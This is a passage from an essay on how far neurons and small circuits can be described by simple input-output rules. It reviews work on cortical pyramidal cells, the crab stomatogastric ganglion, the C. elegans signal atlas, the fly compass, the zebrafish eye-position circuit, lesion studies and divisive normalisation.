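A model can be simpler still if it predicts only the firing rate averaged over many trials. Ostojic and Brunel (2011), in *From Spiking Neuron Models to Linear-Nonlinear Models*, showed that a filter followed by a fixed curve approximates the rate of an integrate-and-fire neuron well under most conditions. The filter weights recent input by how long ago it arrived, and the curve converts the result into a rate.

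The shapes of the filter and the curve depend on background noise from the rest of the network. The filter lasts a couple of milliseconds when the noise is strong, but it oscillates and can last tens or hundreds of milliseconds when the noise is weak. Someone who fitted the two-step model to the same cell in a quiet network and again in a busy one would think the cell had changed, even though the five numbers that describe it were the same.

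Real neurons show a similar effect. Mensi, Hagens and colleagues (2016, *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics*) injected fluctuating currents into six large excitatory neurons from layer 5 of mouse cortex. As the average current rose, the time over which a cell effectively added up its input fell from about 27 milliseconds to 5. A leakier membrane accounted for only part of this change. The team attributed the rest to a firing threshold that rises with the voltage, which makes the cell less responsive to slow changes and keeps it sensitive to fast ones. A model with such a threshold predicted spikes across the whole range better than earlier models did. A fairly compact rule therefore described these cells, but testing them at only one level of input wouldn't have revealed it.

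### From one current to thousands of synapses

Injecting current at the cell body skips most of what a neuron does. The experimenter sets a single value at each moment, whereas a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, normally receives spikes at thousands of synapses across its dendrites. The effect of each spike depends on where and when it arrives and on the activity of neighbouring synapses. Teeter and colleagues list these complications among the limits of their models, along with unreliable synapses and neuromodulation.

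NMDA receptors are a major reason why a synapse's effect depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. They respond to the transmitter glutamate, but they pass much current only if the local membrane voltage is already raised. Two synapses that each produce 1 millivolt alone might therefore produce 4 millivolts together. The current also lasts tens of milliseconds, so the order of inputs can change the result.

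Nobody can control thousands of synapses separately on a real cell, so researchers have used simulated cells instead. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, describes a study with Idan Segev and Michael London, first published in 2021. They took a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell and sent random spikes to its synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained artificial networks to predict whether the simulated cell would fire in each millisecond.

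The team scored each network by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher spike score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5, and they counted 0.991 as a good fit. Networks needed five to eight layers to reach it. The first to succeed had seven layers of 128 channels and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. By contrast, a network with a single hidden unit could copy an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, at an AUC of 0.997.

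When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell and raised the input to keep its firing rate the same, a network with one hidden layer was enough to predict the cell's output. Most of the extra depth therefore came from a single type of receptor, acting on branching dendrites.

Even with an AUC of 0.991, close to the maximum of 1, a copy can produce many false spikes, because real spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If a copy wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of those silent milliseconds, it would produce about two false spikes for every real one.

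A single branch was much easier to describe than the whole cell. A network with four hidden units was enough to predict the effect of nine synapses along one simulated branch, and a person can understand what those units do. For example, one unit responds most when the synapses fire in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. Although the network was trained only on random input, its predictions of the peak voltage for different firing orders had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulation.

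Beniaguev argues in the thesis that evolution, like engineering, favours modular parts with common interfaces, and gives the spike and the synapse as examples. On that view, a neuron can be complicated inside and still pass on its results in a standard form.

### Whether many parameters mean a complicated relation

The deep network that copied the layer 5 cell had about 10 million parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that much of this size came from the choice of network. They designed a model that works more like a neuron. Its smaller version goes through four steps each millisecond:

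1. Each synapse keeps a fading trace of its recent spikes.
2. The model adds up the weighted traces of neighbouring synapses to get a total for each branch.
3. A small network with one hidden layer combines the branch totals with the contents of about 15 memory units and updates those units.
4. The memory units decay at their own rates, and a weighted sum of them gives the probability of a spike.

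On the same simulated data, the models needed very different numbers of parameters to reach an AUC of 0.991:

| Copy of the simulated cell | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Version with branches | 8,104 |

A model's parameter count measures the size of one description of a relation, so it sets only an upper limit on how complicated the relation is. For example, a table of whether an odd number of ten switches are on has 1,024 rows, although the rule can be stated in half a sentence. The deep network had no memory, so it had to recompute the cell's state every millisecond from the past 153 milliseconds of input, whereas the leaky memory model carries the state forward. This difference probably explains much of the deep network's size.

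The relation still isn't trivial. Spieler and colleagues' model fit worse without its hidden layer or with fewer than about ten memory units, whereas the basic integrate-and-fire model has only one changing variable. The version with branches also required information about which synapses were neighbours.

One successful version had 5,329 parameters, still far too many for a rule that a person could follow. But it had 45 branches with 65 connections each, so about 2,925 of these parameters were weights of single connections. Those weights are closer to a parts list than a rule, and any description of a particular neuron will need something like them. The other 2,400 or so mostly describe how the branches combine. Spieler and colleagues caution that their model's parts don't correspond to biological mechanisms, and that the size it needs depends on how good the fit must be.

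Both copies also imitate the same simulated cell, which always gives the same output for the same input, and they lack anything its builders left out. The results show that the electrical part of a neuron, as biophysicists now model it, can be described with thousands of numbers, and perhaps fewer, but they don't show how clean a real neuron's input-output relation is.

### Human neurons and living brains

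Human neurons are larger than rodent neurons. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, the dendrites of a pyramidal cell in the upper layers of human cortex have a total length of about 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Most of this research uses tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud et al., 2025) reviews models based on this tissue. In one comparison, a simulated human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its dendrites at once, while a simulated rat cell could produce only 14.

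To compare the species, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained the same three-layer network on 12 simulated human neurons and 12 simulated rat neurons. They turned each AUC into a complexity index:

Index = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and 0.9 gives 1. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's error was therefore roughly twice as large for the human cells, though small for both. *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for each cell, and the best network for every rat cell performed better than the best network for any human cell. Total dendritic surface area alone accounted for 74% of the variance in the index. Giving every cell rat-type synapses reduced the difference between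 the species but didn't remove it.

Hebrew University's press release about the study, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), suggests that the work could inspire AI built from more complicated units. The index is weak support for this idea because it measures how hard a cell is for one kind of network to copy, and results from the leaky memory model show how much that difficulty depends on the network. The simulations also gave every cell electrically passive dendrites. Shapira and colleagues describe real human dendrites that spike in response to either of two inputs but not to both together, like an exclusive-or gate. Leaving out such spikes could make human neurons look simpler than they are.

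*What can a neuron compute* (2026) examines which input-output relations a neuron could have if its synapses were set up in the right way. Researchers adjusted the strengths and positions of synapses on a simulated layer 5 cell until it could classify images and sounds. The cell could also tell whether an odd number of ten inputs were on, which is a perfectly legible rule, and learn random tables of on/off answers, which aren't legible. The simulation doesn't show that real neurons learn such tasks. But if real neurons can compute the same range of relations, we couldn't tell how legible a particular neuron is from its cell type alone, because that would depend on what it has learned.

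Experiments on real dendrites give some independent support for simple principles. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* uses the patterns of activity that reach a neuron in a living brain to work out how its dendrites should combine inputs. The theory accurately predicted how two types of pyramidal cell responded when experimenters released glutamate at chosen points on the dendrites. Byrnes would expect this kind of result, because a complicated mechanism turned out to have a fairly simple purpose.

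Recordings in living animals usually relate a neuron's spikes to an image or a sound because they can't measure its individual synaptic inputs. The minimodels that Du and colleagues fitted to mouse visual cortex in 2025 captured 71% of the explainable variance, close to the 70.2% in mouse slices. The similarity is a coincidence, because the eye and several stages of other neurons lie between an image and a neuron's response, while the slice experiment tests only the last step, from current to spikes. The responses of the cat neurons that Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues recorded in 2025 varied a great deal when the same images were repeated. That doesn't conflict with the precise spikes in Mainen and Sejnowski's slices, because repeating an image doesn't give the neuron the same current again.

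### What the declared inputs leave out

Even if an investigator could record every spike arriving at a neuron, the recording would miss some influences on the neuron's output. These would complicate a model to different degrees.

**Unreliable synapses** mostly add noise. When a spike reaches a synapse, it releases transmitter only with some probability, and at many synapses in the brain it often fails to release any. If 100 synapses each have a 30% chance of release, about 30 will release transmitter each time, give or take 5. A model can reproduce this variability by drawing random numbers, though it can't predict which synapses will fail. The release probability also depends partly on a hidden state, because a synapse that has just been active may have less transmitter left or may be primed to release more. Modellers usually track this state with one or two extra variables per synapse.

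**Dendrites that release transmitter** give neighbouring cells an input that does not appear in a list of spikes and synapses. In the hypothalamus, neurons that make the hormone oxytocin fire together in bursts every few minutes while a mother suckles her young, and each burst triggers a release of milk. Researchers took decades to explain how the cells synchronise. In a 2008 model that reproduced the bursts, the dendrites released oxytocin and other chemicals, which spread to nearby cells without passing through ordinary synapses. A model can include this input by tracking local concentrations of the chemicals. The group's behaviour is far easier to describe than the mechanism, because "a pulse every few minutes during suckling" covers most of it.

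Synaptic triads in the thalamus are a more orderly exception. In a triad, a fibre from the eye contacts both a relay neuron and a dendrite of an inhibitory neuron, and that dendrite also contacts the relay neuron. The dendrite can release transmitter without its own cell spiking, so a model that includes only the inhibitory neuron's spikes will miss an input to the relay neuron. But the arrangement is fixed wiring, so once it has been identified under a microscope, a model can include it like any other connection.

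**States that last for hours** can go undetected in a short experiment. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food will learn to avoid its taste, but not if the sickness comes days later. In the insular cortex, which processes taste, a new taste sets off two chemical changes within about half an hour. One fades after roughly three hours and the other after eight. Two slow variables might be enough to represent them. But Teeter and colleagues' test currents lasted three seconds each, and the variables would hardly change over a few such tests, so the cell's input-output relation would look clean. If an experimenter tested the cell over several days without recording the animal's meals, the same states would make its responses look noisy.

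**Metabotropic receptors** give a neuron both a hidden input and a slowly changing internal state. Many receptors let ions into the cell directly, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor instead starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, and neuromodulators often act on whole circuits through such receptors. The reactions can change how easily the cell fires, how its synapses learn or which chemicals it makes, for anything from a fraction of a second to days. The number of effects to measure is a bigger difficulty than the number of variables. 100 cell types with 20 such receptors each would have 2,000 separate effects to measure, plus another 19,000 combinations if the receptors interacted in pairs. Many of these effects may be negligible, but finding out which ones would take experiments.

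**Gene expression** is the slowest of these influences. By making more or less of certain proteins, a neuron can change its behaviour for days or permanently, and gene activity in nearby glia also shifts over hours. Most neuroscientists think that long-term learning lies mainly in the synapses, but that doesn't rule out some storage in the cell nucleus. A human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, but many of them could affect a neuron's spikes only through a few properties, such as the membrane's resistance or the firing threshold. A modeller can measure those properties once and ignore the genes when predicting the next few minutes. Predicting the next few months also requires a rule for how experience changes those properties, which can't be found by fitting a model to a three-second test.

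## Small circuits in which every neuron is known

Neurons that are hard to predict individually can still form a circuit that is easy to describe. This is easiest to check in a circuit small enough that researchers can recognise every neuron from one animal to the next. Crabs and lobsters have such a circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles and keeps working for hours in a dish.

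### One rhythm from many different circuits

The ganglion produces a slow rhythm that moves the stomach's teeth and a fast one called the pyloric rhythm. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* describes the main neurons that produce the fast rhythm. One AB neuron and two PD neurons act as a pacemaker, bursting together and inhibiting the other cells. When the inhibition ends, the LP neuron fires in rebound, then the PY neurons fire, and then the pacemaker starts again. This repeating sequence is a fair summary of what the circuit does, and in recordings from 99 lobsters each cycle took about 1.5 seconds on average.

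Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely the parts of the circuit must match to produce this rhythm. They simulated it with three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, joined by seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved realistically on their own. Each of the three synapses onto PY could take six strengths and each of the other four could take five, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. The team simulated every combination:

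(5 × 5 × 6) × (6³ × 5⁴) = 20,250,000 circuits

Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) fired in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with the recordings from the 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits (2.2%), all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

The successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength the team tried. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in the real animal. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the full range. Biologists call it degeneracy when different parameters produce the same function.

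The parameters still matter despite this degeneracy, since about 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test. Each parameter can vary widely only if others vary to compensate. Suppose a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is 16. One crab might have 2 and 8, and another 8 and 2. A model built from their averages, 5 and 5, would have a product of 25 and would fail, although both crabs are healthy. *Beyond Optimality to Understanding Neuronal Circuits* warns of errors like this and recommends measuring as many parameters as possible in each individual.

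In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations is the right way to find out how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues note that a real ganglion also has to work under many chemical conditions, which could rule out some of their solutions.

But measurements in real animals support the main point. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports a two- to sixfold range in the ion channels of many types of crab neuron. The activity of one channel gene in the PD neurons differed three- to fourfold between crabs, but the two PD neurons of any one crab were closely matched. Measurement error would not produce such a match, so the differences between crabs are real. The crabs' rhythms differ much less. Goaillard (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, found that each neuron's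 bursts started and ended at consistent points in the cycle from crab to crab. The most variable of these points, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of only 5% of a cycle.

Nobody has found a simple rule that links all the varying parts. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* describes pairs of channel genes whose expression rises and falls together. But in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found no linear correlation between the LP neuron's synaptic input and its own currents.

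Some of the variation is harmless. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, studied a neuron of the slow rhythm whose branches differ greatly in length between crabs. They released a transmitter at 7 to 20 places on each of ten such neurons and recorded at the cell body. If signals leaked away along the branches, the voltage at which the response changed direction would have appeared to shift with distance, but it typically varied by only 4%. The location of an inhibitory input on the branches can therefore be largely left out of a model of this cell, whereas input location mattered a great deal in the simulated cortical neurons of the previous section.

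### What the normal rhythm hides

Neuromodulators can make the same ganglion produce many different patterns. *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* examines a circuit model in which one neuron receives inhibition from both the fast and the slow rhythm and can join either, depending on which modulators are present. A wiring diagram would look the same in both cases, so a description that predicts when the neuron will fire has to include the modulators among the neuron's inputs.

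The circuit can also adjust to losing its modulators. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal* explains that cutting off the ganglion's supply of modulators disrupts the pyloric rhythm at first, but the rhythm eventually returns without them. An experimenter who observed the rhythm only before the cut and long after it might conclude that the modulators had no role.

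Crabs live in water that can swing between about 4°C and 25°C, and warmth speeds up some processes in a neuron more than others. Over 16°C, a process that doubles in speed with every 10°C becomes 3.0 times as fast, while one that triples becomes 5.8 times as fast. The rhythm speeds up too, but *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) reports that the neurons keep almost the same relative timing from 7°C to 23°C. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, attribute this to a balance between processes that all change with temperature. Harrison's pendulum likewise keeps its timing although its parts change with heat.

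The balance fails when the water gets hot enough. In one ganglion at 31°C, the PD neurons stopped, the LP neuron nearly stopped and a PY neuron fired continuously. The normal rhythm returned when the ganglion was cooled to 11°C. Other ganglia that had behaved alike at moderate temperatures broke down in different ways. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, reproduced this in models of the pacemaker, where cells that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly when warmed. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that extreme acidity and high potassium also expose such differences.

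The temperature at which the rhythm fails also depends on the animal's history. After the winter of 2011–12, when the sea was 6–8°C warmer than normal, Marder and colleagues tested ganglia from four newly caught crabs. The rhythm was normal at low temperatures, so a test at 11°C would have missed the effect, but it survived to higher temperatures than the team had ever seen, in one case failing only at 36–37°C.

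In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes used this ganglion as his example of a simple rhythm with a complicated mechanism, and the evidence supports him. In 2025, *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* called the origin of the pyloric rhythm "still not rigorously understood". Any of Prinz and colleagues' 452,516 solutions will produce a stomach rhythm, but copying a particular crab, including how it copes with heat and modulators, requires finding that crab's own solution. Hanson's hope of one model per cell type would work here only if the model included parameters that researchers measure in each animal. Researchers have also wired electronic neurons into the lobster's circuit to test whether a substitute part can function there.

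### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The ganglion may be unusual because its neurons have only a few jobs. The 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* are a broader sample because they run the whole animal, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well that map predicts one neuron's effect on another.

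The researchers bred worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and glowed more brightly when calcium rose inside them, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded the other neurons in the head. Recordings from 113 worms covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of the pairs covered (6%), stimulating one neuron produced a response in the other consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test. The shortest route through the wiring between the neurons in these 1,310 pairs averaged 2.1 steps, though the signal could have travelled by any route.

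To get predictions from the map, the team built a simulation with the worm's known connections, setting the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and using gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones. But across all pairs, the predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, which means guessing the average response for every pair would have given smaller squared errors. Many pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

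A wrong guess about the strengths or signs of the connections could explain such a failure, so the team adjusted both to fit the measurements as well as possible without adding connections. The fit improved but remained poor. The neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it through small proteins called neuropeptides.

Neuropeptides can also drift between cells that share no synapse. To see how much this mattered, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release neuropeptides. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs in which one neuron responded to the other in normal worms but reliably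 did not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the others, so neuropeptides can act much like ordinary transmitters as well as slowly adjusting a cell's sensitivity.

The 53 pairs are a minimum, because the search would miss a pair that also communicates through synapses. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms, but still poorly. Missing neuropeptides therefore explain only part of the failure. Some of the rest may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing or from the state of each worm. For many pairs, the strength, shape and sometimes even the sign of the response varied between trials and between worms.

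The measured relations were still useful. For each response, the team calculated a kernel, which gives the second neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the first neuron's recent activity. Kernels from the same pair of neurons resembled one another more than kernels from different pairs did. A simulation built from the kernels predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the simulation built from wiring did. This supports both Hanson's view that usable input-output relations exist and Lee's objection that someone has to measure them first.

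The experiment had limits that could make the worm's input-output relations look messier than they are. The worms were immobilised, and even when free they crawled at only 0.02–0.03 millimetres per second because of their added genes, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Stimulating one neuron at a time also can't reveal responses that require two inputs together. The worm's small size may make drifting neuropeptides unusually effective, so the same signals could be slower or weaker in a large brain.

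More recent work has tried to get better results by modelling fewer neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of the neurons that control crawling, stimulates them one at a time in simulation and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' map. Without any input, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours moving forward. Simulating the entire worm is harder because all the relations have to be right at once.

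### A compass and a motion detector in the fly

In parts of the fruit fly's brain, researchers can almost read a circuit's function from its wiring. The best-known case is the fly's compass. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a physical ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves as the fly turns. The patch's position on the ring gives the fly's heading relative to its surroundings.

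Theorists proposed such a ring in the 1990s, before anyone had seen one in a fly. In their models, neighbouring cells excite one another and distant cells inhibit one another, so only one patch of activity can survive. The patch stays in place until a turning signal moves it. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded a patch that behaved this way in flies walking on a ball, even in darkness. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second patch elsewhere on the ring. The original patch vanished and the new one persisted, as the theory predicted.

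Circuits connected to the compass also do arithmetic that people can follow. Suppose that each cell in a ring has a preferred direction φ, and that the cells represent a movement of length A in direction α by firing in proportion to A cos(φ − α). Adding two such patterns cell by cell gives the pattern for the combined movement. For one step north (0°) and one step east (90°):

cos φ + cos(φ − 90°) = 1.41 × cos(φ − 45°)

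The result correctly represents 1.41 steps to the north-east. Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior from a synaptic wiring* that connection strengths in the fly's navigation circuits vary around the ring in this same wave-like pattern, which directly suggested the trigonometry.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, a preprint of the worm study, that even in the fly's compass, learning leaves only some of the many connections working, so that relevant visual inputs can guide it. A wiring diagram shows how the ring keeps track of turns, but not which landmark currently sets which heading.

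The fly's motion detectors are another close match. A cell can detect movement by comparing the light at two neighbouring points after delaying one of the signals. If a spot passes point A and reaches point B 10 milliseconds later, delaying A's signal by 10 milliseconds makes both signals arrive together. For a spot moving the other way, they arrive 20 milliseconds apart. In one classic model, based on a weevil, the cell responds strongly when the signals coincide. In another, based on a rabbit, a delayed signal from the other side cancels the response to movement in the wrong direction.

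In 2016, Jürgen Haag and colleagues stimulated single points in the fly's visual field and found both mechanisms in the same cells, in different parts of the area each cell responds to. A book that Byrnes quotes presents the dispute over the two models as a failure of wiring diagrams, because a detailed map of the fly's circuit in 2017 did not settle which model was right. But the difficulty came partly from treating the two short explanations as rivals.

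Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the wiring to predict neural activity in 64 types of cell in the fly's motion pathways. They built a network with the real connections and fitted the unknown properties of its cells and synapses by training it to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. The method required knowing what the circuit was for, and the team found that it is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to relatively few others.

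### How a zebrafish holds its eyes still

The zebrafish circuit that Vishwanathan and colleagues studied looks much less orderly than a ring. It lies in the hindbrain, in a region that earlier anatomists called "diffuse". When a fish moves its eyes to a new position, a brief command sets the movement off, and other neurons must then stay active to hold the eyes there. They need feedback to do this. If a neuron's activity r normally fades with a time constant τ, and feedback returns a fraction w of it, then after the command ends:

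τ × dr/dt = −r + wr

With feedback of strength w, the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 1 second, 37% of the activity is left after one second without feedback. With w at 0.95, the time constant is 20 seconds and 95% is left after one second. If w rose above 1, the activity would grow and the eyes would drift outward.

The team used electron microscope images of one young fish to reconstruct 2,884 neurons, some only partially, and 75,163 synapses between them. They picked out 540 neurons with strong feedback connections and used an algorithm to group them by wiring alone. This produced two groups, one connected mainly to cells that move the body and the other to cells that move the eyes. The eye group split into a part for each eye, and its neurons were five times as likely to connect within their own part as to the other.

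To predict activity, Vishwanathan and colleagues turned the synapse counts directly into strengths. If N is the number of synapses that neuron i receives from neuron j, the strength is:

W = ± β × N / (all synapses that neuron i receives)

The team used the same constant β for every connection and set its value so that activity persisted. It took the signs of the connections from earlier studies and treated each neuron's output as a simple weighted sum. The model predicted how strongly each neuron's firing would change with eye position. Firing would barely change in the population that receives signals from the balance organs. The size of the change would vary widely among the neurons that hold the position, and it would be largest in those that control the eye muscles.

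Recordings from other fish matched the predicted distributions quite well, except that the muscle-controlling neurons did not clearly split into two levels of sensitivity as predicted. When the team replaced the real synapses with connections wherever two neurons came close, the predictions no longer matched the recordings.

Shuffling the real connections across the whole eye group ruined the model's predictions. But when connections were shuffled only within the two main blocks, the model predicted about as well as when they were shuffled within seven smaller blocks. The exact partners of each neuron therefore mattered little for this test, as Simon's idea of near-decomposability would suggest. The test also gives no evidence for the function of the finer structure, which included a three-step loop in the part for each eye.

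### Are the clean circuits typical?

The wiring of the worm seems to predict much less than that of the fly or the fish, but researchers set it a harder test:

| Circuit | Prediction | Comparison | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm's head | Size of the response in each pair of neurons | The same pairs in living worms | Poor |
| Fly's compass | A single patch of activity that moves with turns | Recordings and stimulation | Good |
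| Fly's motion pathways | Responses of each cell type | 26 studies | Good after training on motion |
| Fish's eye-position circuit | Range of sensitivities in each population | Recordings from other fish | Good |

A model can get the range of sensitivities in a population right while getting every neuron wrong. Vishwanathan and colleagues say predicting single cells might require more detailed models. The worm's wiring did predict which pairs of neurons would tend to have stronger responses. The gap between the two animals would probably narrow if researchers gave them the same test.

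The crab's ganglion also looks messier than the fly's compass partly because researchers have measured different things in the two circuits. The ganglion's neurons connect in much the same pattern from crab to crab, but the strengths of their synapses and the currents inside the cells vary. Researchers judge the fly's compass mainly by its wiring pattern. The compass's cells may vary just as much from fly to fly without disturbing the ring.

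Some of the difference must still be real. A compass has to represent a circle, which greatly limits how its cells can connect, whereas many combinations of currents can make three cells fire in turn. Mineault adds that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that wiring drives their function, while learning drives much of the function of mammalian cortex. Good results in the fly may therefore be weak evidence about the cortex.

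Published circuits may also be cleaner than most, because researchers choose which ones to study. Suppose 10% of circuits are clean, and researchers are nine times as likely to pick a clean circuit as a messy one, or to publish a success with it. Half of the published circuits would then be clean. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that most wiring-based models so far have made predictions about simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings. Prinz and colleagues chose the crab's ganglion over other circuits because it has few neurons and a well-defined output, so it can't show that messy circuits usually have simple functions.

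The zebrafish result is less affected by this bias, because the circuit's wiring had seemed disorganised until someone traced it. But the circuit's function was already well known, which helped the team decide which connections to leave out. Of all these studies, Randi and colleagues' atlas comes closest to a fair sample, because it includes nearly every neuron in the worm's head, whether or not anyone knows what the neuron does.

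Another fair test is to predict a circuit's function before anyone has recorded from it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the wiring that six cell types in the fly's visual system respond to edge orientation and form part of a circuit for recognising shapes. Seung left these predictions for later experiments to test.

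## Recordings and lesions across large brains

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, so nobody can stimulate nearly all of them one at a time, as researchers did in the worm's head. In mammals, the candidate components are usually larger than a single neuron, such as a region of cortex or a population of a few hundred cells. Researchers record from these parts while an animal or person does a task, or study what goes wrong when one stops working.

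### Damage that separates abilities

Some people with damage to the back and underside of the brain can no longer recognise faces, even those of their own family, but still recognise most objects. This doesn't prove that the brain has a separate component for recognising faces, because faces may be harder to recognise than objects. Suppose one system does both jobs, and recognising faces needs 90% of its capacity while recognising objects needs 60%. Damage that leaves 75% of the capacity would then impair only face recognition.

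Damage to a single system of this kind could not impair object recognition while sparing face recognition. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, C.K., with this reverse pattern. After a head injury he had great trouble recognising everyday objects, but he recognised upright faces as well as other people do. The two patterns together make a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another does the reverse.

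A double dissociation can occur without two separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut reported the effects of lesioning an artificial network that linked written words to their meanings. Some lesions impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and others did the reverse, although the network used the same connections for both kinds of word.

Recordings strengthen the case for faces. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues recorded from a small patch of macaque cortex that responded to faces in brain scans, and found that 97% of the visually responsive cells there responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. In 2017 Le Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, half for its shape and half for its surface appearance. Many cells responded roughly in proportion to a weighted sum of these numbers, and responded almost identically to different faces with the same sum.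 This relation is fairly legible, although each cell needs its own 50 weights.

Intervention also provides evidence. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective tissue in a man who had electrodes in his brain to investigate his epilepsy. The man reported that his doctor's face had turned into somebody else's while the rest of the scene stayed the same.

Brain damage can also impair language while sparing other abilities. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men whose strokes or other injuries had severely damaged their grammar. The men struggled to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could still solve subtractions, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets.

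Within the language network, the divisions are much less clear. Many theories give grammar a region of its own, so Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues looked for one in 2020. They scanned people in three experiments:

1. People read sentences that contained either an unexpected word or a grammatical error.
2. People read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure. Brain responses usually shrink when something repeats, so a renewed response indicates sensitivity to whatever changed.
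3. People judged whether the sentences in such pairs had the same meaning.

Both word meaning and syntax produced strong responses throughout the network. Some regions responded more to word meaning than to syntax, but none showed the opposite preference. A search through subsets of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) didn't find a syntax-specific group either. But a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half of them handled syntax, half handled meaning, and the two kinds were evenly mixed, every voxel would look alike. The result is evidence against separate regions for syntax and meaning, but not against separate cells.

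### The same equation in many places

A brain could also have legible parts because it repeats the same operation in different places. The best-known candidate is divisive normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a pool of neurons:

R = γ × Dⁿ / (σⁿ + sum of Dⁿ over the pool)

R is the neuron's firing rate and D is the input that drives it. γ sets the highest possible rate, σ sets how strong the input must be to have much effect, and n averages about 2 in the primary visual cortex (V1).

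Suppose γ is 100 spikes per second, σ is 10 and n is 2. Stripes at the cell's preferred angle and 20% contrast make it fire at 100 × 400/(100 + 400), or 80 spikes per second. Alone, stripes at right angles to these wouldn't make the cell fire, but they drive other neurons in the pool. Adding them at 40% contrast adds 1,600 to the bottom of the fraction, and the cell's rate falls to 100 × 400/2,100, or about 19 spikes per second.

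Versions of this equation also describe how light-sensitive cells in a turtle's eye adjust to background light, how one odour suppresses a fruit fly's response to another, and how neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex respond to the value of one reward when others are available. The mechanisms differ. Inhibition from other neurons produces much of the normalisation in the fly, but seems to play little part in some forms of normalisation in mammalian V1. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* therefore treats normalisation as a computation that neurons can carry out through various mechanisms.

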